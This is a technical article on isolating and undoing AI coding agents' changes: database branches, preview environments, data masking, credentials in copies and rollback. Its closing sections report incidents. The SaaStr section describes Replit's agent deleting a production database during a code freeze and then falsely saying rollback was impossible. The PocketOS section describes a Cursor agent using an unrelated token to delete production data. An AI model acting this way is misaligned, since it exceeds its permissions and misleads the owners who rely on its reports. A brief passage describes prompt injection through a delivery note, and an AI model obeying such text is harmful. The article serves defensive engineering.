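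The expiry date matters more on Databricks. Databricks' *Lakebase Autoscaling pricing* lists storage at $0.35 per GB-month, the same as Neon. Storage for the earlier example, a 100 GB branch with 1 GB of changes, would cost about $0.35 a month with an expiry date and $35 without one. New branches expire after one day by default, and the owner can extend this to 30 days. These prices date from a preview before billing began in January 2026, and Databricks called them indicative. The preview price for compute was $0.111 an hour for a unit with about 2 GB of memory, the same price per GB of memory as Neon's Scale plan.

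An agent can fork a database only as far back as its retained history goes. In the failure-reproduction example, the agent needs a copy from before the fault, so seven days of history are not enough if the owner notices the faulty transaction a week and a half after it ran. Databricks keeps one day of history by default. Longer history costs $0.20 per GB-month on both Databricks and Neon, but Neon charges this only for root branches, not for the branches that agents make from them.

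Snapshots last longer than the history, but Neon limits manual snapshots to 100. Neon suggests that platforms take one after every change an agent makes, so that users can return to any version of their application. A user who sends 20 prompts a day would reach the limit in five days, and the platform would then have to delete old snapshots. Scheduled snapshots don't count towards the limit, but they run at set times and may not capture the database's state just before a bad change.

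An owner who lets agents create branches freely may also want to limit spending. Neon's spending notifications send an email at 80% and 100% of a chosen amount but don't stop anything. Its consumption limits suspend compute when a project reaches a quota. A branch belongs to the same project as its parent, so if the agents used up the quota, the live shop's database would presumably stop as well. It is less risky to cap the size of each branch's compute and set an expiry date for every branch.

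## Preview environments for testing a proposed change

A preview environment runs the changed application at its own web address while customers keep using the old version. The team can use it to test whether the whole shop works with the refund agent's change, which they can't tell from the new code in the worktree and the realistic orders in the database branch alone. Teams usually create one preview environment for each pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the main code.

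### From pull request to removal

Suppose the refund agent has changed the shop's code so that a refund also restocks the returned goods. The agent pushes its branch and opens a pull request. The shop runs on Render, a hosting service, and the owner has turned on automatic previews.

Render builds the code from the agent's branch and starts a copy of every service the shop defines, according to Render's *Preview Environments*. A service can fail at this point even if the unit tests passed, for instance because the new code reads a setting that exists only on the agent's machine. Render's *Preview environments as agent sandboxes* says that tests and code review can't fully check whether a migration applies, whether the service boots or whether its configuration resolves.

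The preview also needs a database, and the faults it can reveal depend on the data inside:

| Database | What the agent can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Whether the tables exist and the pages open | Anything that needs an order |
| Seeded by a script | The kinds of refund the script's author thought of | Unusual orders from past years |
| Branched from live data | Refunds on real orders | Anything that depends on other users |

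Render's copy of the database starts empty. The owner can supply a seeding script, but Render runs it only after the first successful deployment. So if the shop applies migrations during deployment, the agent's migration runs on empty tables. A migration that adds a required column without a default value succeeds there, but fails on any table that already has rows.

A branch would expose that fault at once. In *Database Branching in Postgres*, Pierce recommends creating a branch when a pull request opens and deleting it when the request closes. Tsechoev (2025) writes in *Full-stack preview environments with DBLab 4.0* that, without branching, teams that want realistic data often share one database between previews or wait hours for a full clone. Both writers work for companies that sell database branching.

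Render then posts a link to the preview on the pull request. An automated browser test opens the preview, buys a mug, refunds it and checks that the stock count has gone back up. If the count is wrong, the agent reads the test output and server log, then pushes a fix, and Render updates the preview. The reviewer can open the same link and try a partial refund, which the test doesn't cover.

Render deletes the preview when someone merges or closes the pull request. It can also delete previews after a set number of days without a new commit, but by default they don't expire. The logs should outlast the preview so that people can investigate faults that appear after the merge.

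### Copying the whole application

Render gives each change a preview with its own processes, database and address, and Upsun, another hosting company, does the same for every git branch. Two agents working in separate previews can therefore rename the same column without affecting each other. The previews still share outside services, such as the payment provider, and anything else the owner chooses to share. Render, for example, lets an owner use one database for every preview.

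Upsun estimates that a full copy takes minutes to create, compared with seconds for a worktree. Services can start at the same time, so the wait depends mostly on the slowest build and on loading the data. Signadot's *Ephemeral Environments* (2026) cites vendor figures of about 3 minutes on Qovery and 5 to 10 minutes in an example from Okteto. Creating one managed database on Release takes 5 to 6 minutes unless the platform has prepared it beforehand.

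Some applications also have parts that are hard to copy. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek mention old databases that nobody has touched for years and no script can recreate.

### Running only the changed services

Uber has thousands of services, so copying them all for each change is impractical. *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) describes a system that deploys only the changed services and runs them beside the production versions.

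Suppose the shop has grown to 40 services, and the refund agent has changed two of them, `refunds` and `stock`. In a system like Uber's, a test would work as follows:

1. The system starts one instance of each changed service and records its address under the preview's name.
2. The test sends a request with that name in a header, a labelled field that travels with the request.
3. The request passes through the normal web gateway. When the gateway calls `refunds`, a routing program sees the header and sends the call to the changed version.
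4. `refunds` copies the header into its call to `stock`, which goes to the changed version too.
5. `stock` calls `invoices`. The preview has no version of its own, so the call goes to the normal one.

Only the two changed services are separate. The other 38 are shared, and so are the databases unless someone arranges otherwise. Uber limits the damage with test accounts. Any trip a test rider books counts as a test trip, so it doesn't summon a real driver.

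*Preproduction Deploys* (Carroll, Anand and Guo, 2021) describes how Coursera, an online education company, runs test requests against staging databases, which it copies from production every day without the sensitive data. New records in these copies get much higher ID numbers than those in production, so that a cache holding both is unlikely to confuse them. A change to a table's structure still needs its own database, because the existing versions of all other services must keep working with the shared staging database.

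The main technical weakness is that every service has to copy the header into its next call. If one doesn't, the request silently goes to the old version, and the test may pass without running the agent's code. Uber's system also falls back to the production version when it can't find the preview's address, so it shows developers which requests missed their changed service. No request is in progress when a background job runs, so the program has to store the header with the job. Otherwise, the old `stock` service may process a refund that the new `refunds` service created.

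Sharing also makes a preview depend on the systems it shares. Coursera's previews run inside its production system, so an outage there also stops testing. Tests can also strain production in unusual ways. Coursera launches at most two new degrees in a typical month, but its tests create hundreds every day. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting problems as minor. A team can share a staging cluster instead, which protects customers, but then someone has to keep that cluster working and up to date.

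### How cost grows with services and open changes

If an application has *N* services, *k* changes are open and each changes *c* services, full copies need *N* × *k* running instances. Request routing needs *N* + *c* × *k*, including the shared set. Signadot, which sells request routing, gives these figures for *N* = 40 and *c* = 2:

| Open changes | Full copies | Request routing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 |
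| 10 | 400 | 60 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 240 |

The difference in cost is probably smaller than the difference in the number of instances. Render lets previews use fewer and cheaper instances than production, and previews on Laravel's hosting service shut down when idle. A team with three services and ten open changes would run 30 small instances instead of 13, which may cost less than modifying every service to pass on a header. Signadot itself considers full copies a good fit for applications with fewer than about ten services.

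Large applications have more to gain. Signadot reports that Brex, a financial company with more than 800 services, cut its infrastructure costs by 99%, or about $2 million a year, after it stopped making full copies. The time to create a preview fell from 30–60 minutes to under five. Signadot says its own previews start in "seconds", so most of that remaining time may go into building the changed code.

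Agents can raise *k* faster than the number of pull requests grows, because an agent may deploy every attempt. Coursera's developers already worked this way. In one week of May 2021, the company made 4,048 test deployments of its browser applications and released 165 of them to users.

### Differences from production

A preview usually has one or two visitors, so a reviewer is unlikely to trigger bugs that depend on people acting at the same time. For example, faulty code may refund a customer twice if two employees click "refund" on the same order within a fraction of a second.

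Previews also tend to have fewer and smaller servers. Render's sample configuration replaces a 1 GB database plan with a 256 MB one and turns off automatic scaling. Uber's SLATE runs a single instance of each changed service. Suppose the agent's code keeps a half-finished refund in the web server's memory. The code works in a preview with one server, but if the live shop has three and spreads requests evenly between them, about two-thirds of the follow-up requests reach a server that has no record of the refund.

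Hosting services differ on whether scheduled jobs run in previews. Vercel sends its scheduled requests to the production deployment, so a nightly stock count wouldn't run in a preview. According to a reply on Vercel's forum, this avoids using computing resources to run jobs in hundreds of deployments. andy-8337, who asked the question in *Workaround for CRON jobs on Preview*, objects that it makes previews less like production. Deno does run scheduled jobs on git branches. But running jobs in previews can produce duplicates. In *Cron jobs running from Preview Deployments*, Nika, a user of the hosted database Convex, describes getting five Slack messages from one job, four of them from old previews.

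A preview environment usually replaces live outside services with test accounts or stubs, which are small programs that return prepared answers. With a payment provider's test account, the preview can show that the agent's code sends a valid refund request. A stub that approves every refund can't show how the shop behaves when the provider is slow, rejects a request or reports a failure two days later.

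### A migration that passes in the preview

The refund agent's code has to find every stock change that belongs to an order. To make this faster, its pull request includes a migration that adds an index:

`CREATE INDEX ON stock_changes (order_id);`

The preview database has 500 rows of sample data. PostgreSQL builds the index in a few milliseconds, the tests pass and the reviewer approves the change.

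The live shop records ten stock changes a second. After 100 days, the table has

10 × 86,400 × 100 = 86.4 million rows.

Suppose building the index takes two minutes at that size. An ordinary `CREATE INDEX` lets other programs read the table but blocks writes until it finishes. Every sale has to record a stock change, so checkouts stop. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default, and if each blocked sale holds one, the shop uses them all within about ten seconds. Pages that only read data then fail too.

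On a database branch with all 86.4 million rows, the migration would also have taken about two minutes, which might have made the reviewer suspicious. But the tests would still have passed, because no sales were being recorded on the branch. To reproduce the fault, the preview needs both the full data and a script that keeps writing to the table during the migration.

The agent can avoid the problem with `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which allows writes while it builds the index. It takes longer and can't run inside a transaction. Many migration tools open a transaction automatically, so the agent may have to change a setting in the tool.

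Even a branch with a full copy of the data may not reveal problems with other migrations. Adding an optional column normally locks the table for only a few milliseconds, so it finishes instantly on an idle branch. But if a sales report is in the middle of a three-minute query on the live table, the migration waits for the report, and every later query on that table waits behind the migration. Setting PostgreSQL's `lock_timeout` to two seconds makes the migration fail if it can't get the lock in that time, so it stops blocking the shop's queries.

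### Evidence on faults caught

The available figures on previews for agent-written changes come from vendors, and a short search found no independent measurements. The most detailed account is Signadot's *How Bitso Scaled Delivery with Coding Agents*. Bitso, a Latin American financial company with more than 200 services, replaced full copies and unreliable shared environments with routed previews. Its deployments rose from 664 to 1,400 a week, and the share that caused a failure fell from 5.2% to 0.9%. These figures imply a drop from about 35 failures a week to about 13.

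The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the previews. Signadot also credits coding agents and other investments in Bitso's platform. Bitso had also started deploying the exact build it had tested instead of making a separate one for production. If agents split work into smaller changes, the failure rate per deployment could fall even if the previews caught nothing extra.

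Uber (2024) tests every change to its core backend systems in routed sandboxes before merging it. Incidents per 1,000 changes fell by 71% in 2023. This evidence is useful because Uber doesn't sell preview environments, but the company's figures cover all its testing, with no separate results for agents.

Uber also had to deal with false alarms, which could send an agent off to repair correct code. If a test of correct code passes 90% of the time, three attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to 99.9%. With 300 such tests, the chance that at least one still fails is

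1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Uber therefore made its tests more reliable and runs each one against the changed and unchanged code at the same time. If both runs fail, the fault is probably in the test or production, not in the change.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a related study, attributes 21 of about 300 rejected fixes (6.9%) to failed builds or automated tests. This figure is a poor measure of how many faults such checks catch, because an agent often corrects a failed build and the pull request then goes ahead.

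A preview is also less likely to help if nobody opens it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 pull requests from agents and people. Among those that changed both an application and its deployment setup, 43.1% to 56.2% were merged without inspection, with a median time to merge of under 31 minutes. For these changes, only automated tests could have caught a fault in a preview, and a preview that took an hour to start would often have been ready after the merge.

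## Production data and credentials inside the copies

Tests on real orders catch more faults, but those orders contain customers' names, addresses and purchases. A faithful copy of the shop also includes its credentials, such as the passwords and keys its programs use to reach the database, the payment provider and the email service. Deleting the copy doesn't cancel the keys or delete records the agent has already sent elsewhere.

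### Where customers' records go

Xata states that copy-on-write branches contain exactly the same data as their parent, including private information. Neon and Databricks branches also include all rows by default. But Supabase branches start without data to protect production records, according to the company's *Branching*, though the owner can choose to include them. PlanetScale branches can start with data only if the owner turns on the feature described in *Data branching*.

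Suppose the refund agent works on a full branch and, in round 5 of 20, queries 50 orders with failed refunds. The harness sends the whole context with every call, so the model provider receives those 50 customers' details 15 times, once in each remaining round, unless the harness trims them.

The agent's work can create more copies of the data. The harness may save the conversation to disk so that the owner can resume it. A failing test may print a customer's order to a log that the testing service keeps. The agent may also paste a real order into a new test and commit it, which puts the customer's address into the project's history. Deleting the database branch removes none of these copies, and restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure to another company.

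A branch can also keep records that the shop has deleted. If a customer closes her account on Tuesday, her details remain in a branch forked on Monday until someone resets or deletes the branch.

### Schema-only branches and synthetic data

The simplest protection is to give the agent the tables without their rows. Neon's *Schema-only branches* describes this as a beta feature. The branch shares no storage with the original and can hold up to 3 GB on the Launch plan or 20 GB on the Scale plan. It counts as a root branch, and Launch allows five of these per project, including the live one, so at most four agents could each have a schema-only branch at once. If someone later restores such a branch from the live database, Neon copies the rows too.

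The owner then has to fill the tables with synthetic data (invented customers and orders). It exposes nobody but takes work to produce and, like a preview's seeding script, tends to miss unusual orders. Neon quotes a customer, Alex Klarfeld of Supergood.ai, who says his company tests on a full copy of production data instead of putting effort into a synthetic dataset.

An agent could write the script that generates the data. But if it first reads live orders to see what they look like, the model provider receives those orders anyway. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent only the table definitions and some summary statistics, such as the share of orders with partial refunds.

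### Masking and what it leaves identifiable

Masking keeps the real rows but replaces values that identify people. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a beta feature that creates a branch with the real data. The owner then chooses a masking function for each sensitive column and starts the masking job. Nobody can connect to the branch while the job runs, but the branch contains real records before it starts. The agent should therefore get the connection details only after the job has finished.

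Mistakes in the masking rules can leave real values in place. According to Neon's *Data anonymization API reference*, updating the rules replaces the whole set. If a script adds a rule for `phone` before the job starts without resending the existing rules for `name` and `email`, the names and email addresses stay unmasked. Someone also has to add a rule whenever a new column contains personal data.

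Other tools mask the data earlier. Xata's *Data Anonymization* describes a tool that masks values while copying them from the live database, typically once a night. Agents can then fork branches from a copy that never contained the original values in the masked columns, though its data may be a day old. *Database Lab data masking and obfuscation* describes masking on the production server, which requires extra setup on the live database but means personal data never reaches the system that makes the copies.

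Masked values also have to be consistent with each other. If a customer's email address appears in two tables, both need the same replacement, or the agent will see a mismatch that doesn't exist in the live database. Xata's tool can replace the same input with the same value every time. Neon's masking doesn't fully enforce the database's constraints, so the owner has to choose a special function for email addresses that must be unique. The owner also can't reset a masked Neon branch, and has to create and mask a new one to get fresh data.

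Even correctly masked records can identify people. Suppose the shop replaces names and email addresses but keeps postcodes and dates of birth, because delivery prices and birthday discounts depend on them. Ruth is one of 25 customers in her postcode. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, the chance that any of the other 24 shares hers is about

24 / (60 × 365) ≈ 0.1%.

A neighbour who knows Ruth's date of birth can almost certainly find her row and read all her orders.

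The owner could reduce this risk by keeping only the decade of birth and the region. A region with 5,000 customers born across six decades would have about 830 per decade. However, the agent could no longer reproduce a bug in the birthday discount. Ruth's order history might still identify her, because few people buy the same three items on the same three days. A rule for the `name` column also misses names in free text, such as a delivery note that reads "leave with Ruth's son at number 12".

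### Data-protection law and test copies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may use personal data for and how long it may keep that data in identifiable form. Both limits apply to test copies. In *Sheet n°11*, the French regulator, CNIL, advises developers not to use production data for development or testing because this diverts the data from its original purpose. In *Personal Data Breaches*, the Spanish regulator, AEPD, advises limiting the exposure of real data in these environments and warns that a test system open to the internet can become a gateway to other systems.

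In April 2018, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a test database after a technical fault, according to Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*. An ethical hacker accessed the copy in September 2019. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that the Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints because it had not deleted the copy after fixing the fault.

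Digi appealed, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the two limits. CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2022) addresses both. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation*, the court ruled that copying customer data to run tests and fix errors can be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. This is more permissive than the French advice. A company that branches its live data to fix a particular bug and then deletes the branch would have a much stronger case than one that keeps the branch for a year.

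An expiry date helps with this, but the default may depend on how someone creates the branch. Neon's web console preselects deletion after one day for schema-only and masked branches. Branches created through Neon's API have no expiry date by default, and agents are likely to use the API. Logs and saved conversations that contain customers' details need their own deletion dates.

### A live key works from inside the copy

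Isolating an agent's storage doesn't limit what the agent can do with the credentials in its copy. When the payment provider receives a request with the shop's key, it checks whether the key is valid and what the key permits, but it normally can't tell whether the request came from the live shop or a disposable copy. An agent that can change only a branch of the database may therefore still be able to spend the shop's money.

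Suppose the owner copies the shop's `.env` file into the refund agent's worktree and changes only the database address:

| Setting in `.env` | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Address and password of the branch | Change data on the branch |
| Live payment key | Charge and refund real customers |
| Live email key | Send messages to real customers |
| Token for the hosting account | Anything the token permits, possibly including deleting the live database |

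The agent tests its fix on order 4817. The branch records the order as refunded, and the payment provider sends the customer £40. When the owner deletes the branch, the record of the refund disappears but the customer still has the money. The live database still lists the order as paid, so an employee could refund it a second time.

The hosting token is the most dangerous credential in the file. Techzine reports that an agent working on a staging task at the software company PocketOS deleted production data using a token with overly broad permissions.

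### How credentials get into copies

Some tools copy credentials automatically. Conductor, a program that runs agents in worktrees, copies ignored files that match `.env*` by default, according to its *Files to copy* documentation. That pattern also matches `.env.production`. OpenReplay's *Using Git Worktrees with AI Coding Agents* recommends copying `.env` and changing only the port and database address, so any live payment or email key in the file still works. Linking to the file instead gives the agent the same keys and lets it change the owner's settings.

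Leaving out `.env` may not be enough. A worktree shares the project's whole history, so an agent can find a key that someone committed years ago and later deleted. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that over 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A memory snapshot can also preserve the payment key, even if the agent deleted `.env` before the snapshot.

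A database branch can have the same passwords as the live database. Neon's *Protected branches* explains that database users on a new branch have the same passwords as on the parent by default, and Databricks' *Protected branches* describes the same default for Lakebase. The connection details for the branch and the live database then differ only in the server address, so an agent that finds the live address in a configuration file can log in to the live database.

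The owner can keep live passwords out of new branches by marking the live branch as protected before creating any others. Neon and Databricks then generate new passwords for every new branch. Neon offers protected branches only on its paid plans, and Databricks allows one per project. A branch that already existed probably keeps the live password, since resetting a branch from a protected parent preserves the branch's current password.

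Restricting permissions on a branch doesn't protect the live database. On Lakebase, a user who loses permission to delete orders on a branch can still delete them in the live database. Neon warns that when the live password changes, existing branches keep the old one until the owner resets it on each of them. If the old password has leaked, it still gives access to any customer records in those branches.

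### Measurements of leaked credentials

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The difference may partly reflect what people build with Claude Code, such as new projects that connect to many outside services. GitGuardian points out that developers still decide which changes to accept and publish.

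The company found 24,008 different credentials in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. Popular setup guides often tell users to put keys directly into these files. If an owner does this and commits the file, every agent that later works in a worktree of the project gets the keys.

In November 2025, an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different credentials in 294,842 places, or about nine places for each credential. Removing a key from one file would often have left it in several others. Of the affected machines, 59% were used to build and test code automatically. Teams often delete such machines after each job, but this doesn't protect keys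 that have already been stolen.

These figures don't show how often worktrees or database branches leak credentials, because GitGuardian didn't measure them separately.

### Reducing the authority of a copy

Each copy can have its own credentials that don't work on live systems. Supabase gives every branch separate API keys and replaces some secrets, such as the password for sending email, with placeholders. Features that depend on those secrets don't work on the branch until someone replaces the placeholders. For payments, the owner can use the provider's test key, so no real money moves. Setting this up for every service takes time, and some services have no test mode.

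Short-lived credentials limit the damage from copies that nobody deletes. If a token expires after an hour, it is useless in a log or memory snapshot that someone finds next week. The agent can still use all of the token's permissions during that hour, so the token also needs narrow permissions. If the owner restores a machine from an old snapshot, its programs need a new token before they can continue.

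Another option is to keep the real key outside the sandbox. The agent's program sends a request with a placeholder key to a proxy, a separate program that handles all its outgoing requests. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The agent can't print or commit the real key, and a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't contain it. But if the proxy forwards every request to the payment provider, the agent can still refund every order. The proxy therefore also has to check the requested action, for example by allowing the agent to look up payments but not make refunds.

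Having a proxy add the key takes more work than giving the key to the sandbox. To add the key to an encrypted web request, the proxy usually has to decrypt the request, so programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Some services require each request to be signed with the key, so the proxy has to sign it. Databases use different protocols and need a proxy of their own.

The owner can also restrict which addresses the sandbox can reach. The refund agent might need only its database branch, the model provider and a package registry. The sandbox then blocks connections to the live database and the payment provider, even if the agent finds valid credentials for them. The list of allowed addresses has to be precise, because including the database provider's whole domain would also let the agent reach the live database. The list also needs updating, since installing a package may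 involve a download from an unlisted address.

On the Scale plan, Neon can limit protected branches, such as the one holding the live database, to approved network addresses, while other branches accept connections from anywhere. This stops an agent in the cloud from connecting with the live password, but not an agent on the owner's laptop if the laptop's address is approved.

Limits on outgoing connections matter most when the copy contains text from strangers. A customer could write instructions in a delivery note telling the agent to send its credentials to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. A sandbox that blocks the address stops the transfer even if the agent follows the instructions. However, the attackers behind Shai-Hulud 2 put stolen credentials in GitHub repositories that they created with their victims' tokens. Many coding agents need access to GitHub, so a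 list of approved addresses would often have allowed that transfer.

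## One-click rollback of a live application

An agent's mistakes can reach users when its work is deployed, or sooner on some platforms where the agent works on the live application from the start. The owner then needs a way to restore a working version. Old code can fail on a newer database, so several platforms save the code and database together and can restore both with one action.

### How a combined restore works

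Replit hosts applications that people build by instructing its agent. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent creates a checkpoint at milestones such as a finished feature. Each checkpoint contains the project's files, installed packages, configuration, conversation and database contents.

Replit launched a version of this feature in May 2025 on top of Neon's database branches. Neon describes what happens when a user picks a checkpoint from, say, three days ago:

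1. Replit requests a database branch that starts at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon starts a temporary compute for the branch.
3. Replit loads the git commit from that checkpoint, builds the old code and connects it to the branch. It also resets the agent's memory to that moment.
4. The user tries out the old version. If the user confirms the rollback, Replit replaces the current database with the branch.

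The current application doesn't change until the last step, so a user who has picked the wrong checkpoint can pick another before then. Neon typically keeps up to seven days of history for these databases. Git keeps commits much longer, so an old checkpoint's code may still be available after its data is gone.

For platforms that take a database snapshot after every change, Neon suggests storing each snapshot's ID with the matching code version, for example in a separate database. If the list of versions were in the application's own database, restoring Monday's snapshot would delete Tuesday's entries, making it hard for the user to return to Tuesday's version. The restored database keeps its network address, so the application loses its connections only briefly.

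Neon adds that platforms often restore these snapshots directly onto the production database. This works well for an application that only its author uses. In an online shop, customers write to the same database, so the restore undoes the agent's mistake but also deletes any orders placed since the snapshot.

In July 2025, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverted "any database changes". A rollback now leaves the database alone by default. The owner can choose to include the development database, but the production database needs a separate restore. Restoring both the code and the production data therefore takes more than one click, but this is the better default for a live shop. If the agent has only broken the checkout page, the owner can bring back the old code and keep every order.

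### Restoring to a chosen moment

Point-in-time recovery uses PostgreSQL's write-ahead log to return a database to any moment in its retained history, not only to moments when someone took a snapshot. On an ordinary PostgreSQL server, an administrator loads an earlier full backup onto a new server and replays the log until just before the mistake. On Neon and Lakebase, the owner can instead create a branch at that point in the log.

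Suppose the shop takes 200 orders an hour and has a snapshot from 09:00. At 09:40, the agent runs a migration that should tidy up phone numbers but empties the delivery address of every existing order. Nobody notices until 11:10, when a warehouse employee can't print labels.

| The owner restores | Orders lost |
|---|---|
| The 09:00 snapshot | 200 × 130/60 ≈ 433 |
| The moment just before 09:40 | 200 × 90/60 = 300 |

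Point-in-time recovery restores the 133 orders placed between 09:00 and 09:40, but not the 300 that came after the mistake. PostgreSQL's log contains changes to particular pages, and later changes build on earlier ones, so the server can't skip the agent's migration and replay the rest.

A restore still loses orders that customers have paid for, and how many depends on how quickly someone notices the damage and how long the restore takes. If an alarm had gone off at 09:45 and the owner had restored the database at once, the shop would have lost about 17 orders. If the restore takes half an hour and the shop stays open on the damaged database, another 100 disappear when the owner switches to the restored database.

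To stop at the right moment, the owner has to know when the mistake happened. The harness's record of tool calls may give the exact time. PostgreSQL also lets a program write a named restore point into the log, so the harness could add one before each risky command.

For this mistake, the owner can keep the 300 new orders by creating a branch from just before 09:40, reading the old addresses from it, and copying them into the live orders whose address is still empty. This works only if the owner knows exactly what the agent changed, which is harder to establish after a long session with many commands. If a full restore is the only option, the damaged database is worth keeping until someone has copied the new orders out of it.

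### Experiments with later writers

Waghmare and Sufi, whose whole-file restores erased a second writer's later edits, also tested two more careful ways of undoing an agent's change. They used four versions of a text file, which differed in character set and line endings. All four gave the same results:

| Method | Second writer changed another paragraph | Second writer changed the same line |
|---|---|---|
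| Restore the whole file | Second writer's work lost | Second writer's work lost |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit | No restore, work kept | No restore, work kept |
| Three-way merge | Agent's edit removed, work kept | No restore, work kept |

A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file after it, and the current file. It identifies the agent's changes from the first two versions and reverses only those changes in the current file. If another writer has since changed a line the agent edited, a person has to decide which text to keep.

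The same kind of loss occurred in SQLite, a small database that runs inside another program. The agent created a table, a second writer added a row to it, and the undo step dropped the table along with the new row. Afterwards, the database matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the two states would have missed the loss. A more careful undo step checked for later changes, found the new row and left the table in place.

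In git, the obvious undo command, which moves the branch back by one commit, removed the wrong commit. A contributor had committed after the agent, so the command took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file remained on disk.

Changes to individual rows were easier to reverse. The test program recorded a row's value before the agent changed it and restored that value only if the row still held the agent's value. Edits to other rows survived, and if someone had since changed the same row, the newer value stayed. The address repair above likewise fills in only addresses that are still empty.

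These were small, artificial examples, and the second writer always finished before the undo began. In a live shop, an order can arrive between the check and the restore, so both have to happen in one transaction that blocks other writers.

### SaaStr and Replit, July 2025

Three well-documented deletions show how rollback works when an owner needs it. SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, with eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr had not realised that development and production used the same database.

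The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported instead that he recovered the data manually, but his own post is better evidence of what he did.

The rollback worked, and the danger came from the agent's wrong advice about it. Replit's documentation already described how to restore the database, but SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to that documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand while the retained history expired. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began to separate development and production databases automatically.

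### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning. His course platform ran on Amazon's cloud and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recounts that on the evening of 26 February he asked Claude Code to add a second website to his existing Terraform setup. The agent had advised keeping the two projects apart, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. He was using a new laptop and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again.

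Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, and Grigorev didn't object. At about 23:00, the command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

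Grigorev expected to restore that night's 02:00 backup. Amazon's event log showed that the backup had existed, but deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots, including that one. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he hadn't known this would happen.

Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and made it available 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows, and Grigorev writes that Amazon "restored everything". If the snapshot was the 02:00 backup, though, it can't have included anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

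### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials while working in the staging environment on Friday 24 April. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the application. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the production volume within nine seconds.

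Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost in the end. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident entry, lists "significant data loss". Crane's post gives the same impression, but he wrote it before the recovery ended. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that on Sunday Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who had the data restored within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,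 Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

Railway therefore most likely recovered all the data. Crane had just criticised Railway in public, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. But nobody independent has compared the data, and Abdelwahab doesn't explain how PocketOS combined the recovered data with what customers had entered into the three-month-old copy since Saturday.

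It is also unclear which backup Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane could not see or restore any of these backups himself, so for about two days his company's recovery depended on reaching the right person.

### What a rollback needs

A backup has to be stored where deleting the original can't delete it too. Grigorev's automated snapshots and Crane's volume backups were not, and a second copy with the same provider may not be either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted all the data of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the copies in another region. UniSuper survived because it had backups elsewhere. The provider made that mistake, but an agent with broad credentials could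 delete a whole account just as completely. Database branches share stored data with their parent, so they can't replace an independent backup.

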